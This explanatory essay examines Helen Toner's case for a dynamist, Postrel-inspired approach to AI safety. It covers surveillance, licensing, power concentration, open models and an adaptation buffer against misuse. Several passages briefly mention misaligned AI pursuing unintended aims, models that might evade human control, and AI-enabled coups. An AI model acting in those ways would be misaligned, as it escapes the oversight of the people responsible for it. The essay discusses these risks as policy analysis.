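# Helen Toner's case for a dynamist approach to AI safety

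## Postrel's distinction and the dispute over AI safety

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, advocates and funders whose main concern is catastrophic harm from advanced AI. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Helen Toner (2025) argued that some of the policies this community favours seek safety through central control, at the expense of people's freedom to experiment and adapt. She still accepted that the dangers were real. Her argument relies on two terms, dynamism and stasis, from a 1998 book about American politics by the journalist Virginia Postrel.

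Toner knows the AI safety community well. According to her author page, AI Frontiers' *Helen Toner*, she worked as a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much AI safety research, and then studied the Chinese AI industry from Beijing as an affiliate of Oxford University's Center for the Governance of AI. Since 2019 she has worked mainly at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that studies AI, semiconductors and biotechnology for policymakers. In Silicon Valley she is better known for her two years on the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In 2023 she and three other members voted to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman. She told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that she was the only board member with strong professional roots outside the West Coast, so the tech industry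 could do less damage to her reputation. In a footnote to the essay, she tells readers who still see the vote as a "safetyist plot" that the board acted because Altman was "not consistently candid". She was therefore criticising a community that many of its opponents already considered her part of. She posted the essay on 12 May 2025 on her Substack, *Rising Tide*, as well as on AI Frontiers.

### Dynamism and stasis

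Postrel begins the first chapter of *The Future and Its Enemies* with an early 1995 episode of *Crossfire*, a CNN programme that set liberals against conservatives. The producers seated the anti-technology activist Jeremy Rifkin on the left and the futurist Ed Cornish on the right, beside the conservative columnist Pat Buchanan. But Buchanan and Rifkin agreed with each other. Both thought the new high-tech economy was destroying jobs, and both wanted the government to bring back an older world of work. Postrel concluded that the Cold War had kept such people on opposite sides, and that now it was over, "left" and "right" no longer predicted how people felt about the future.

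Trade was one of her examples. In 1994 Buchanan and Rifkin signed a letter against the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main treaty on world trade, together with the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the feminist Gloria Steinem and the antifeminist Phyllis Schlafly. Conservative opponents of such treaties worried about national sovereignty and liberal ones about social justice, but both wanted the treaties rejected. Immigration produced a similar coalition. In 1998 the Sierra Club, an environmental group, asked its members whether it should call for lower immigration to help end US population growth. The founders of Earth Day and of the radical group Earth First! backed the measure, which put them on the same side as Buchanan. The members rejected it by 60 per cent to 40.

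Postrel thought these allies shared a wish for stasis, "a regulated, engineered world" that values stability and control. Dynamism is her name for the opposite ideal, "a world of constant creation, discovery, and competition". She calls a society dynamic only if its changes come about through variation, feedback and adaptation. In The UnPopulist's *Can Liberalism Make Peace Between the Future and Its Enemies?*, Postrel complained that reviewers often took her to approve of all change. She said a dynamic society needs criticism and competition because plenty of experiments are bad ideas.

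Postrel divided stasists into reactionaries, who prize stability and would restore a real or imagined past, and technocrats, who prize control. Technocrats like progress, but they want somebody to plan and direct it. She recalled the Nixon administration's 1974 draft scheme for rationing petrol, which would have given drivers 33 gallons a month in cities with good public transport, 37 in cities with fair public transport, and as many as 41 elsewhere. In a 2025 interview with Geoff Kabaservice, *The libertarian prophet of the abundance movement, with Virginia Postrel*, she said that technocracy had been the dominant form of government in liberal democracies for a century or more. Whether dynamists get what they want therefore depends largely on which side technocrats join. Postrel does not claim that people sort neatly into these types; somebody may, for example, want both fewer limits on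 house-building and a very strict drug regulator.

### The argument from dispersed knowledge

Postrel prefers dynamism because of a claim about knowledge that comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, as another economist explained in Knowledge Problem's *Progress and Its Enemies*. The knowledge people need to improve anything is scattered among millions of them, each of whom knows their own circumstances, wants and trade. Much of it is tacit, meaning that people act on it without being able to put it into words. It also changes, and some of it does not exist until somebody tries something and sees what happens. A central authority cannot collect such knowledge, however able its staff, so a single plan for everyone will rest on a small part of what the society knows. Many separate attempts will draw on far more of it, provided that other people remain free to criticise the results, copy the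 good ones and drop the rest.

In a talk that became Reason's *Dynamism, Stasis, and Popular Culture*, Postrel compared the dynamist and stasist views of knowledge to two trees. Dynamists picture knowledge as an elm, whose trunk of common facts divides into countless twigs far from one another. Stasists picture it as a royal palm, with a bare trunk and a few fronds, and think the people at the top can grasp everything that matters.

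She used television ratings as an example of a general rule that fails in particular cases. American politicians in the 1990s wanted television sets to contain a V-chip, a device that blocks programmes according to their rating. Nearly everyone in the debate agreed that no such rule should keep *Schindler's List*, Steven Spielberg's film about the Holocaust, off the screen. The film then became the first broadcast to carry the rating that the chip would block, and the next day a congressman said that it should never have been on public television.

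Postrel takes another example from industrial policy. In 1988 Charles Ferguson of MIT wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* that most experts expected American microelectronics to fall into "permanent, decisive inferiority" within ten years unless business behaviour and government policy changed deeply. The experts were worried about Japanese memory chips, but by 1999 microprocessors, software and networks drove the industry. One bad forecast proves little about planning in general, and Postrel chose her examples to suit her case. Still, this one shows the kind of error she has in mind, since the experts may have been right about memory chips but were wrong about products they had given little thought.

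Postrel acknowledges that the process can be painful. The original Luddites, she told The UnPopulist, were hand weavers who had prospered from mechanical spinning and then lost their work to power looms, at a time when unemployment could mean that their children starved. She would still have allowed the looms, and thinks that a richer society can ease such transitions through redistribution. She favours a few broad, rarely changed rules, within which people can make and test more specific arrangements of their own. In a passage from her book reproduced by the economics blog Cafe Hayek (2021), she contrasted these with the technocrats' rules, which are meant to "control outcomes".

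Postrel separates the two camps partly by whether they see mistakes as "permanent disasters, or the correctable by-products of experimentation". The argument for trial and error holds only where people survive their mistakes and can learn from them. They nearly always do in fashion, housing and microchips, but many people in the AI safety community doubt that the same will be true of very capable AI.

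### The disputes of 2023 and 2024

Their worries are mainly about misalignment and misuse. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend, at worst leading to a loss of human control. Misuse occurs when people deliberately use AI to do harm, for example to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Both worries centre on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Misuse is especially hard to prevent with open models, because anyone can download and run their trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and the developer cannot recall the copies.

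In 2023 these worries reached national politics and provoked a backlash, in which Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), was one of the loudest voices. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that in June he called the fear of AI a "moral panic" of the kind that Luddites bring to every new technology. He called those who preach it "Baptists" and those who take advantage of it "Bootleggers". His language was harsher by October, when he wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) that any slowing of AI would cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented were "a form of murder". He also listed "existential risk", "risk management" and the "Precautionary Principle" among the names of a sixty-year campaign against technology and life. Axios, in *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), judged that he had a powerful argument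 about the harm of slowing innovation but had spoiled it with a list of enemies.

The next year's dispute was over SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have made companies run safety tests on models costing more than $100 million to train, as Brice (2024) reported in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*. The bill responded to fears that people could use such models to attack critical infrastructure or create biological or cyber weapons. Carnegie Endowment's *All Eyes on Sacramento* (2024) pointed out that many companies had promised to test for these risks, but no law required them to. Supporters argued that without a law, careful developers would lose ground to less careful ones. a16z wrote in an open letter that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and discourage investment and small business. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed it, in part because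 it regulated the development of models and not their harmful uses, according to Communications of the ACM. Fortune (2024) observed that the argument looked at first glance like a clash between AI "doomers" and "accelerationists". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

### Why Toner thinks the usual charges miss

Toner picked two accusations out of these quarrels. One is that safety advocates oppose technology, and the other is that they are "safetyists", people who want to remove every source of risk from the world, whatever must be given up. The label is still used, for example by a writer at the newsletter From the New World attacking a forecast in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

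Neither accusation fits the people Toner knows. She describes them as nerdy early adopters who admire the industrial revolution. The community also has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. As for risk, people in the community like to think in expected values, multiplying the worth of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. People who reason this way often like long shots, such as a venture capital investment that will probably fail but might pay off enormously.

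Her evidence here is personal acquaintance, which is stronger against the first charge than the second. Somebody who treats human extinction as an almost limitless loss and reasons in expected values may accept almost any sacrifice to make it slightly less likely. This reasoning differs from the safetyist's, but the resulting policies may look much the same to an outsider.

Toner read Postrel's book on the recommendation of Adam Thierer, a libertarian AI policy analyst, and thought it better explained what annoys the critics. A person can love technology and welcome risk, yet still believe that some authority has to steer a technology once it is dangerous enough. Postrel allowed for this combination. She warned that her distinction was not between technophiles and technophobes, or between optimists and pessimists, and her technocrats favour progress. Toner does not use the word "technocrat",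 but one of her quotations shows that she has the type in mind. She quotes Postrel as writing "[Stasism] does not allow such turbulence", but Postrel's sentence begins with "Technocracy", and the lines after it describe a system in which people with new ideas must justify them to boards and commissions.

The critics' own words partly support her. Andreessen talked of murder in his manifesto, but he also appealed to Hayek, arguing that the real information lies with those closest to the buyer and that "centralization will starve you to death". When a16z objected that SB 1047 would hurt open-source developers and small entrepreneurs, it was defending decentralised experiment in terms that Postrel would recognise. Other objections fit less well, because Google, Meta and OpenAI had large businesses to protect and the opponents' concern for American competitiveness has little to do with trial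 and error. The meaning of "dynamism" has also shifted. Postrel told Kabaservice that a16z uses "American dynamism" to mean technology for national security and law enforcement.

Toner criticizes some policies and a certain tone, and says she does not think AI safety is inherently stasist. She takes from Postrel the question of who decides and how many other people remain free to try something different. That question applies to a proposal such as licensing the developers of frontier models, whether or not the person proposing it is enthusiastic about computers.

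## The safety proposals Toner calls stasist

Toner calls some of AI safety's policies and habits stasist, but not the field as a whole. Her targets include a philosophy paper about surveillance, the belief that fewer AI projects are safer, the 2023 push for licensing, and the habit of planning towards a fixed end state. She also criticises nonproliferation, the policy of limiting dangerous capabilities to a few trusted holders.

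### The vulnerable world

Toner's least favourite paper on existential risk is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thanks her in it for comments. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he puts down to luck, and it cannot put a ball back.

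Bostrom's main example is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Making a bomb turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them the secret. A government could have closed the physics departments, but the students it sent home would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. After losing a few cities, the government might have confiscated glass and batteries and raided homes.

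Bostrom therefore claims that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot watch their citizens closely enough to stop nearly every serious crime, and the world has no reliable way to solve global problems that affect nations' vital interests. People's motives also vary so much that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

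Bostrom also considers weapons that reward whoever strikes first, small harms that add up to ruin when millions of people profit from them, and experiments that go wrong in unforeseen ways. For dangers between states, he looks to stronger global governance. For easy nukes, he proposes surveillance after ruling out the alternatives. Secrets leak or other people rediscover them, nobody can withdraw common materials from the whole economy, and threats of punishment do not stop people who are ready to die. He estimates that even halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because very few of them might be enough to cause the worst damage a technology allows.

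The remaining option is to catch people before they act. Bostrom pictures everyone wearing a "freedom tag" round the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI would screen the recordings and pass anything suspicious to human officers. At about $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. Governments might have only hours or days of warning before a black ball, so they would have to build the system in advance, even if they left most of it switched off.

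He does not recommend this, and he offers "no judgment" on whether the case for surveillance outweighs the case against. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He concedes that a captured world government "might never allow experiments with alternatives", which is close to Postrel's complaint about central planning. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in some biology laboratories.

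Toner accepts that Bostrom may have meant the paper as a neutral exploration. She is bothered by its influence on people who now assume that only top-down control can deal with a sufficiently dangerous technology. When she criticises it, they often ask her what else anyone could do about a black ball. She answers in a footnote that if black balls are real, humanity is probably doomed. She adds that a lot of AI safety thinking focuses on remedies for black balls without seeming to care how bad those remedies would be in a world without black balls. She also suspects that many dangerous technologies are dark grey, meaning that society can affect how much harm they do, and thinks it is a mistake to presume they are black.

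This does not refute Bostrom's conditional claim. Toner gives no reason for her remark about doom, while he thinks that a state making full use of current technology could contain the dangers in a good part of the easy-nukes range. Her point about grey balls is better, but his definition already allows for it, because a technology is black only relative to a society that cannot police or coordinate well enough. Difficulty does not make a technology safe either. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make a pathogen that could kill billions, he would still expect somebody to destroy civilisation within a few years.

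Her complaint about worlds without black balls is the strongest of the three. Bostrom writes that the reason for surveillance is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and he leaves most of surveillance's drawbacks out of his paper. Anyone who wants to turn the paper into policy has to estimate both the probability and the drawbacks, which people would bear whether or not the urn held a black ball. Neither Bostrom nor Toner estimates either. Her objection therefore works against readers who treat the paper as a policy programme, but it doesn't address Bostrom's worry that a society that waits for proof may have no time left to build any safeguards. Bostrom admits that the urn is a crude picture, because inventors often get some clue to a ball's colour before they draw it, and David Manheim has proposed an alternative.

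### Fewer projects, and who controls them

For a long time, Toner writes, people in AI safety assumed without much question that it would be better to have fewer leading AI projects, perhaps only one. They were thinking of the period when developers get close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual work as well as people can. If no one knew how to align it yet, a few developers could agree to be careful more easily than many could. A government would also have fewer companies to oversee.

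Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, gave this view a mathematical form. In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, so at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

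If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The teams stop lowering their safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at total safety if μ/(*en*) is 1 or more. With μ = 1 and full enmity, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. With half the enmity, it falls to zero for two teams and 60 per cent for five. Because the formula multiplies enmity by the number of teams, halving either one reduces the risk equally.

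More teams can also make the race safer. When each team knows its own capability but not the others', only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are many teams. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3 per cent for two teams and about 1.3 per cent for five. Armstrong and colleagues considered such cases unusual, and their main advice on the number of teams was to encourage groups to merge. They also found that the race is safest when nobody knows anyone's capability, which is awkward for people who recommend transparency, as Toner does.

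The model leaves out most of what a dynamist cares about. The teams race only once, so nobody learns from an earlier mistake. A success counts the same no matter who wins or what the winner then does to everybody else. On these assumptions, merging all the teams has no downside, because the model has no variable for the power of the team that remains.

Toner reports that the community has started to take that power seriously, and she partly credits Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI whistleblower and the lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*. He began circulating a draft of his argument in mid-2024 and published it with the AI Futures Project in April 2025 as *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He used to think that openness would cause an intense race that somebody careless or power-hungry would win, and that the best protection was for "good guys" to reach AGI first. He now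 believes that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway. He points out that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

Kokotajlo expects that, by default, a company would hide its AGI for some months. A few dozen people would have to work out whether the system was trustworthy, and an equally small group of executives and officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously. He thinks they would most likely end up with a misaligned system that they believed was aligned. If the system was aligned, they would hold unprecedented power, and even good people would be tempted to abuse it.

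His argument should carry weight with the safety community because it starts from the community's own worry about misalignment. He guesses that openness would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower on the problem. He wants the public to know what the latest systems can do, and companies to let at least ten thousand outside researchers study them. He does not want developers to publish their models' parameters, which terrorists could then use. He later told 80,000 Hours that if one to five companies each ran many copies of a few top models, about ten "minds" would decide almost everything. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) also lists concentration between AI projects among the things that make a coup more likely.

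From outside the community, Jeremy Howard of the AI teaching group fast.ai had argued that centralised power was the greater danger. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) compares an AI model to a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee that people will do no harm with it. He concluded that a regulator who insists on safe models must keep most people away from the models themselves and let them use only a restricted service such as ChatGPT. The staff of a few companies would still have full access, and could use it to build better models faster than anyone else. Other groups would steal the models or spend the roughly $100 million he thought it would take to train their own. Those who succeeded could become "more powerful than any state".

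Howard would regulate risky uses of AI and support open models, so that the many people who want to protect others have the best tools. This is a good argument about software flaws, which defenders can repair, but it is much weaker for something like easy nukes, where one attacker can destroy a city however many people want to defend it. Kokotajlo's compromise addresses this problem by keeping the parameters private, but somebody would still have to decide which researchers to trust.

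### Licensing, from proposal to practice

Howard was replying to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) had published a few days before. It focuses on models that might be able to design biochemical weapons or evade human control. Such abilities can appear unpredictably, and developers may not notice them without intensive testing, so rules that apply only after release may come too late. One contributor wrote for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience that industry self-regulation would increasingly fall short. Licensing was only one of the paper's options, but Toner recalls that for months policy people focused on existential risk treated it as their standard recommendation. As Lawfare reported, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley also called for licences for advanced models.

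In August 2023 Toner, who was still on OpenAI's board, helped run two workshops on how such a regime could work. She and Timothy Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, presented their conclusions in *Regulating the AI Frontier*. They found it hard even to define what the law should cover. A definition based on the newest models would keep changing as the field advanced, while one based on risk would eventually include models far behind the frontier. A threshold based on computing power would be easy to measure but would tempt developers to evade it, much as people split bank transfers to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit.

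Toner and Fist thought licences for training frontier models would be difficult to introduce at the time, because regulators had little expertise and developers had no mature practices that a licence could require. They preferred to start with a register of large models, so that the government could learn what companies were building.

These were practical objections, and Toner and Fist were open to a fuller regime later. In her 2025 essay, Toner used licensing as an example of stasis. Howard had gone further, writing that a licensing board could become the most powerful group in the world.

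In 2026 the US government created something like a licensing system without a licensing law. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that President Trump first delayed an order on voluntary reporting, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a slimmer version. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, it directed national security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and to design a framework under which developers could volunteer unreleased models for assessment. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* noted that the order ruled out "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", but argued that the test would lay the foundation for a mandatory regime.

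Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic had no practical way to separate foreign users from American ones, so it suspended both models for everyone. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Tech Policy Press, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain*). The same day OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). The Commerce Department then lifted the controls, less than three weeks after imposing them, and Anthropic's models returned on 1 July.

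Observers still disagree about why the department acted. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* reported that some blamed Anthropic for sharing a model with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission. Others saw a new stage in the administration's quarrel with Anthropic over limits on the Pentagon's use of its models. EFF, a digital rights group, objected that other models with similar hacking abilities faced no export controls, and that the restrictions kept security teams from using the best models to find and fix flaws. Rozenshtein thought the legal authority was plausible, while an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog called export law a strained fit.

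The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In September the campaign group Protect Democracy went to court for information about it (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October an analysis in Lawfare treated the result as a de facto licensing system. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…* (Conner 2026) noted that the public still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

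The case gives good grounds for fearing discretionary power, but it is a poor test of the licensing that advocates proposed in 2023, which would have applied standards and tests before release. The Commerce Department acted after release and without agreed thresholds, against a company already in dispute with the administration. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "the worst version" of a licensing regime. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that any regulatory choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power". In this case, though, officials used a choke point that already existed in export law. The Institute for Law and AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* had named export regulations as a promising route two years earlier.

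Opposing a licensing law is therefore not enough to keep officials from having this power. A statute with published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal might have restrained Lutnick more than he was without one. It would also be closer than a secret framework to Postrel's broad, rarely changed rules. But it could have made government permission a permanent condition of releasing a model, whereas this ban lasted less than three weeks.

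### Theories of victory

People in some AI safety circles ask each other for their "theory of victory", an account of how the arrival of advanced AI could end well. Toner says this question is fairly common, though less so than asking for someone's "p(doom)" (their probability of catastrophe) or "timelines" (how soon they expect very capable AI). She agrees that working backwards from a goal is a fine way to think about strategy. Someone who campaigns to slow AI down, for example, should know what they would do with the extra time.

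The essay *Four visions of Transformative AI success* is an example of this kind of thinking. In one vision, AIs do specifically what humans want them to do. People who favour it typically assume that relatively few big organisations will train and run the systems, though many more will use them. Some want this arrangement for the long term, but more see it as a safe way to reach a different future.

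Toner complains that people fixate on one outcome. In the vast majority of the theories she has heard, a single project builds AGI, whether it is international, American or run by the "good" company, and people put off working out what happens next. She is reporting conversations, so it is hard to check how typical they are, but Kokotajlo's old hope that good guys would build AGI first fits her description.

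Her distrust makes sense if Hayek was right about knowledge, because nobody could describe the best end state in advance. A plan for one project to win also gives up other attempts that people might have learned from. Toner hopes instead for what Postrel called "emergent, complex messiness".

A defender of the habit could reply that some outcomes have to be settled beforehand, because a permanent takeover by an AI or a dictator would leave no chance to try again. Toner accepts that such disasters would end dynamism. Her own goal is a new equilibrium with room for decentralised experiment and risk-taking, which she thinks may differ from today's institutions as much as they differ from feudalism. That is also a theory of victory, although it is more about how a society can change than what it should look like. She does not explain how people would reach this equilibrium if one project pulled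 far ahead of the rest.

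## What a dynamist approach to AI safety would involve

Toner expects many AI safety people to reply that dynamism is no help if all the humans are dead or powerless. She agrees, and proposes thinking of advanced AI's dangers as threats to a dynamic future. These dangers include catastrophic misuse, misalignment, people using AI to take power and keep it, and humans gradually giving up their ability to steer events.

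### Human agency

Toner makes human agency a core part of dynamism, which rules out an economy of AI systems that goes on creating, discovering and competing after all humans have died. Such an economy might count as dynamic by Postrel's definition. Toner concedes that Postrel did not write about this directly, but doubts that Postrel would celebrate a world in which wealthy corporations invented and competed while most people could not take part. In a footnote, Toner writes that dynamism without human agency leads to the outlook of e/acc ("effective accelerationism"), an online movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. She describes the result with Bostrom's phrase "a Disneyland with no children".

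A government or company could therefore prevent every AI catastrophe and still fail if it did so by taking control of the technology and of everyone who might misuse it. Most people would then have lost the freedom that Toner wants to protect.

With this condition, Toner adds a moral claim that humans should be the ones who experiment and choose. Hayek's argument about knowledge doesn't support that claim, because a market of AI traders might use scattered information better than any market of people. Evidence that trial and error works well can't support it either. Toner admits that aiming for dynamism may not differ much from aiming for "human flourishing" or "democracy", but she thinks using Postrel's term is a more honest way to convey that decentralised societies are messy and that people who take risks sometimes fail.

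In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Toner gave two reasons why AI might concentrate power without anyone planning it. Training the best models is enormously expensive, and strict rules could protect the few companies able to comply with them. Asked how to avoid this, she said she didn't really know. She thinks neither concentration nor maximum diffusion is the answer, and says this view is more pessimistic than people assume, because the risks of both may be high. Her best hope is that, with luck, progress will be gradual enough for other developers to catch up, and no danger will be so decisive that somebody has to manage it centrally. Taxes and antitrust law could spread the gains, but she does not expect them to solve the safety problems.

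Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. Someone at the high end will accept a lot of concentration of power to reduce that risk. Toner did not try to settle the number. She wants people who think concentration is necessary to be much more alarmed by it, and to work out what evidence would justify it, what guardrails it needs and how to disperse the power afterwards.

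### Postrel's five rules

Toner says of solutions, "I don't really have them." Instead, she looks for existing AI policies that have the five features Postrel gives for "dynamist rules".

| Postrel's rule, in paraphrase | Policies Toner matches with it |
|---|---|
| 1. Let people, alone or in groups, act on what they know | Transparency, whistleblower protection, open models |
| 2. Apply rules to simple, general units that people can combine in many ways | None |
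| 3. Let people make lasting promises that others can understand, believe and enforce | Transparency, whistleblower protection, third-party audits |
| 4. Protect criticism, competition and feedback | Transparency, whistleblower protection, open models |
| 5. Set a framework in which people can create competing, more specific rules | Third-party audits |

If developers have to disclose what their models can do, outsiders can decide how to respond, and can criticise a company that breaks its word. Whistleblower protection lets them do the same with facts that a company would rather keep quiet. Auditors can check whether developers have kept their commitments, and several auditing bodies could each write their own detailed standards. Open models let people outside the big companies use, test and study AI. They might also fill the gap at rule 2, because programmers can build them into products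 the original developer never thought of.

The rules are loose enough that people could use them to defend many policies. An advocate of licensing might say that a licence satisfies rule 3 because it makes a developer's promises enforceable. The matches between policies and rules show that some safety policies are compatible with dynamism, but they would not be enough to settle a close case.

Toner supports open models, with one exception. She wants "some precautionary friction" before developers release frontier models openly. She told 80,000 Hours that she wants American companies to offer open models about as good as the best open ones from elsewhere, but doesn't want them to race to open their best models, which people understand least. She has signed on to the ATOM Project, AI researcher Nathan Lambert's campaign for competitive American open models. A lag of 6, 12 or 18 months before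 opening a frontier model would let developers test it while they could still withdraw it or add safeguards.

She also favours defensive technology, which helps people manage the dangers of other inventions. Supporters call this strategy differential technological development or defensive accelerationism. She "can't easily map it" onto Postrel's five rules, probably because the rules concern who may try things, while defensive accelerationism concerns what people should build first. A funder who backs vaccines ahead of more capable AI is judging where technology ought to go, although others remain free to disagree and fund other things.

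In the interview she suggested other measures that might help whichever danger turns out to be greater: wider AI literacy, more technical staff in government, AI systems that monitor other AI systems, and research into why models behave as they do. She also praised SB 53, California's successor to the vetoed SB 1047, as a triumph of sensible policymaking. It was a smaller step than SB 1047, with smaller potential benefits and risks. She thinks people in AI safety, many of whom trained in mathematics, computer science or philosophy, are too quick to reject a measure because it is only a partial solution.

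### Why nonproliferation gets harder

*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (April 2025), published a month before the dynamism essay, contains Toner's most developed proposal. She agrees that AI's growing abilities in coding and science could help terrorists hack a power grid or release a new pathogen. She also agrees that some people will certainly try, that society cannot reliably stop them, and that one success might kill thousands or millions. But she rejects the common conclusion that the only way to manage this danger is to keep models with these abilities from spreading.

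She found the clearest version of the argument in a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. To keep AI from terrorists, they proposed tracking advanced chips so that the wrong people do not get them, guarding the parameters of dangerous models against theft, and building safeguards that make models less likely to help an attacker. They proposed a different plan, based on deterrence, for the race between great powers.

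Toner objects to the aim of keeping a capability out of reach indefinitely, not to any of the measures in itself. To explain why, she distinguishes two kinds of target. A frontier target is whatever systems are most advanced at the moment. Developers need huge clusters of chips to build them, so a government can find and watch the few who try. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice to make smallpox in a garage. The first model with that ability may be extremely expensive, but the cost of building another falls quickly.

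Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could monitor a few big enrichment plants. Eventually, they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective. For the same reason, she thinks export controls on chips can't stop someone from putting eight of them in a basement, but can realistically limit who is able to assemble hundreds of thousands.

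The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of about 13 each year, halving roughly every three months. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 after one year and about $6 after two.

Epoch AI's figure measures the cost of using models, whereas Toner's chart shows the cost of training them. Training costs limit how many organisations can build a dangerous model, and running costs limit how much an attacker can do with one. If a developer publishes its model's parameters, attackers can use the model without paying to train it, so they can get a capability well before it becomes cheap to build.

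### The adaptation buffer

Opponents of nonproliferation often show only that it would be draconian and would not work, which Toner says doesn't help at all with the underlying danger. She proposes treating the time before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

For cyberattacks, she suggests warning critical infrastructure operators and helping them improve their security, building defensive tools with the best models, and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment, and improving disease monitoring. Many of these measures do not involve AI. She says the list is only a sketch because she is not an expert in either field.

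People can make a buffer end later through limited delays, such as keeping the newest models private for months or years before anyone releases an open equivalent. They can also make it start earlier by forecasting particular capabilities sooner. In April 2025, Toner thought the buffer for AI help with making known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help.

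She does not promise that this will be enough. If progress is so fast that several new kinds of attack arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil, she doubts society would cope. A new technique might suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Infrastructure companies might find it very hard to change how they operate.

Interviewing Toner for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin raised a harder case. Many people reject buffers because they see no practical way to adapt to a world in which amateurs can start pandemics. Toner replied that nonproliferation would not work there either, so effort should go mainly into resilience. She also thinks people overstate how inevitable terrible misuse is. One person had told her how easily an attacker could poison a water supply downstream of the treatment plant, and another had described making a bomb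 from things sold beyond airport security. She knew of nobody who had done either. This is some evidence that few people want to do such things, but it does not answer Bostrom, who thinks that very few would be enough if the weapon were bad enough. A contagious pathogen might be such a weapon, because the harm may spread much further than it would from a poisoned water supply.

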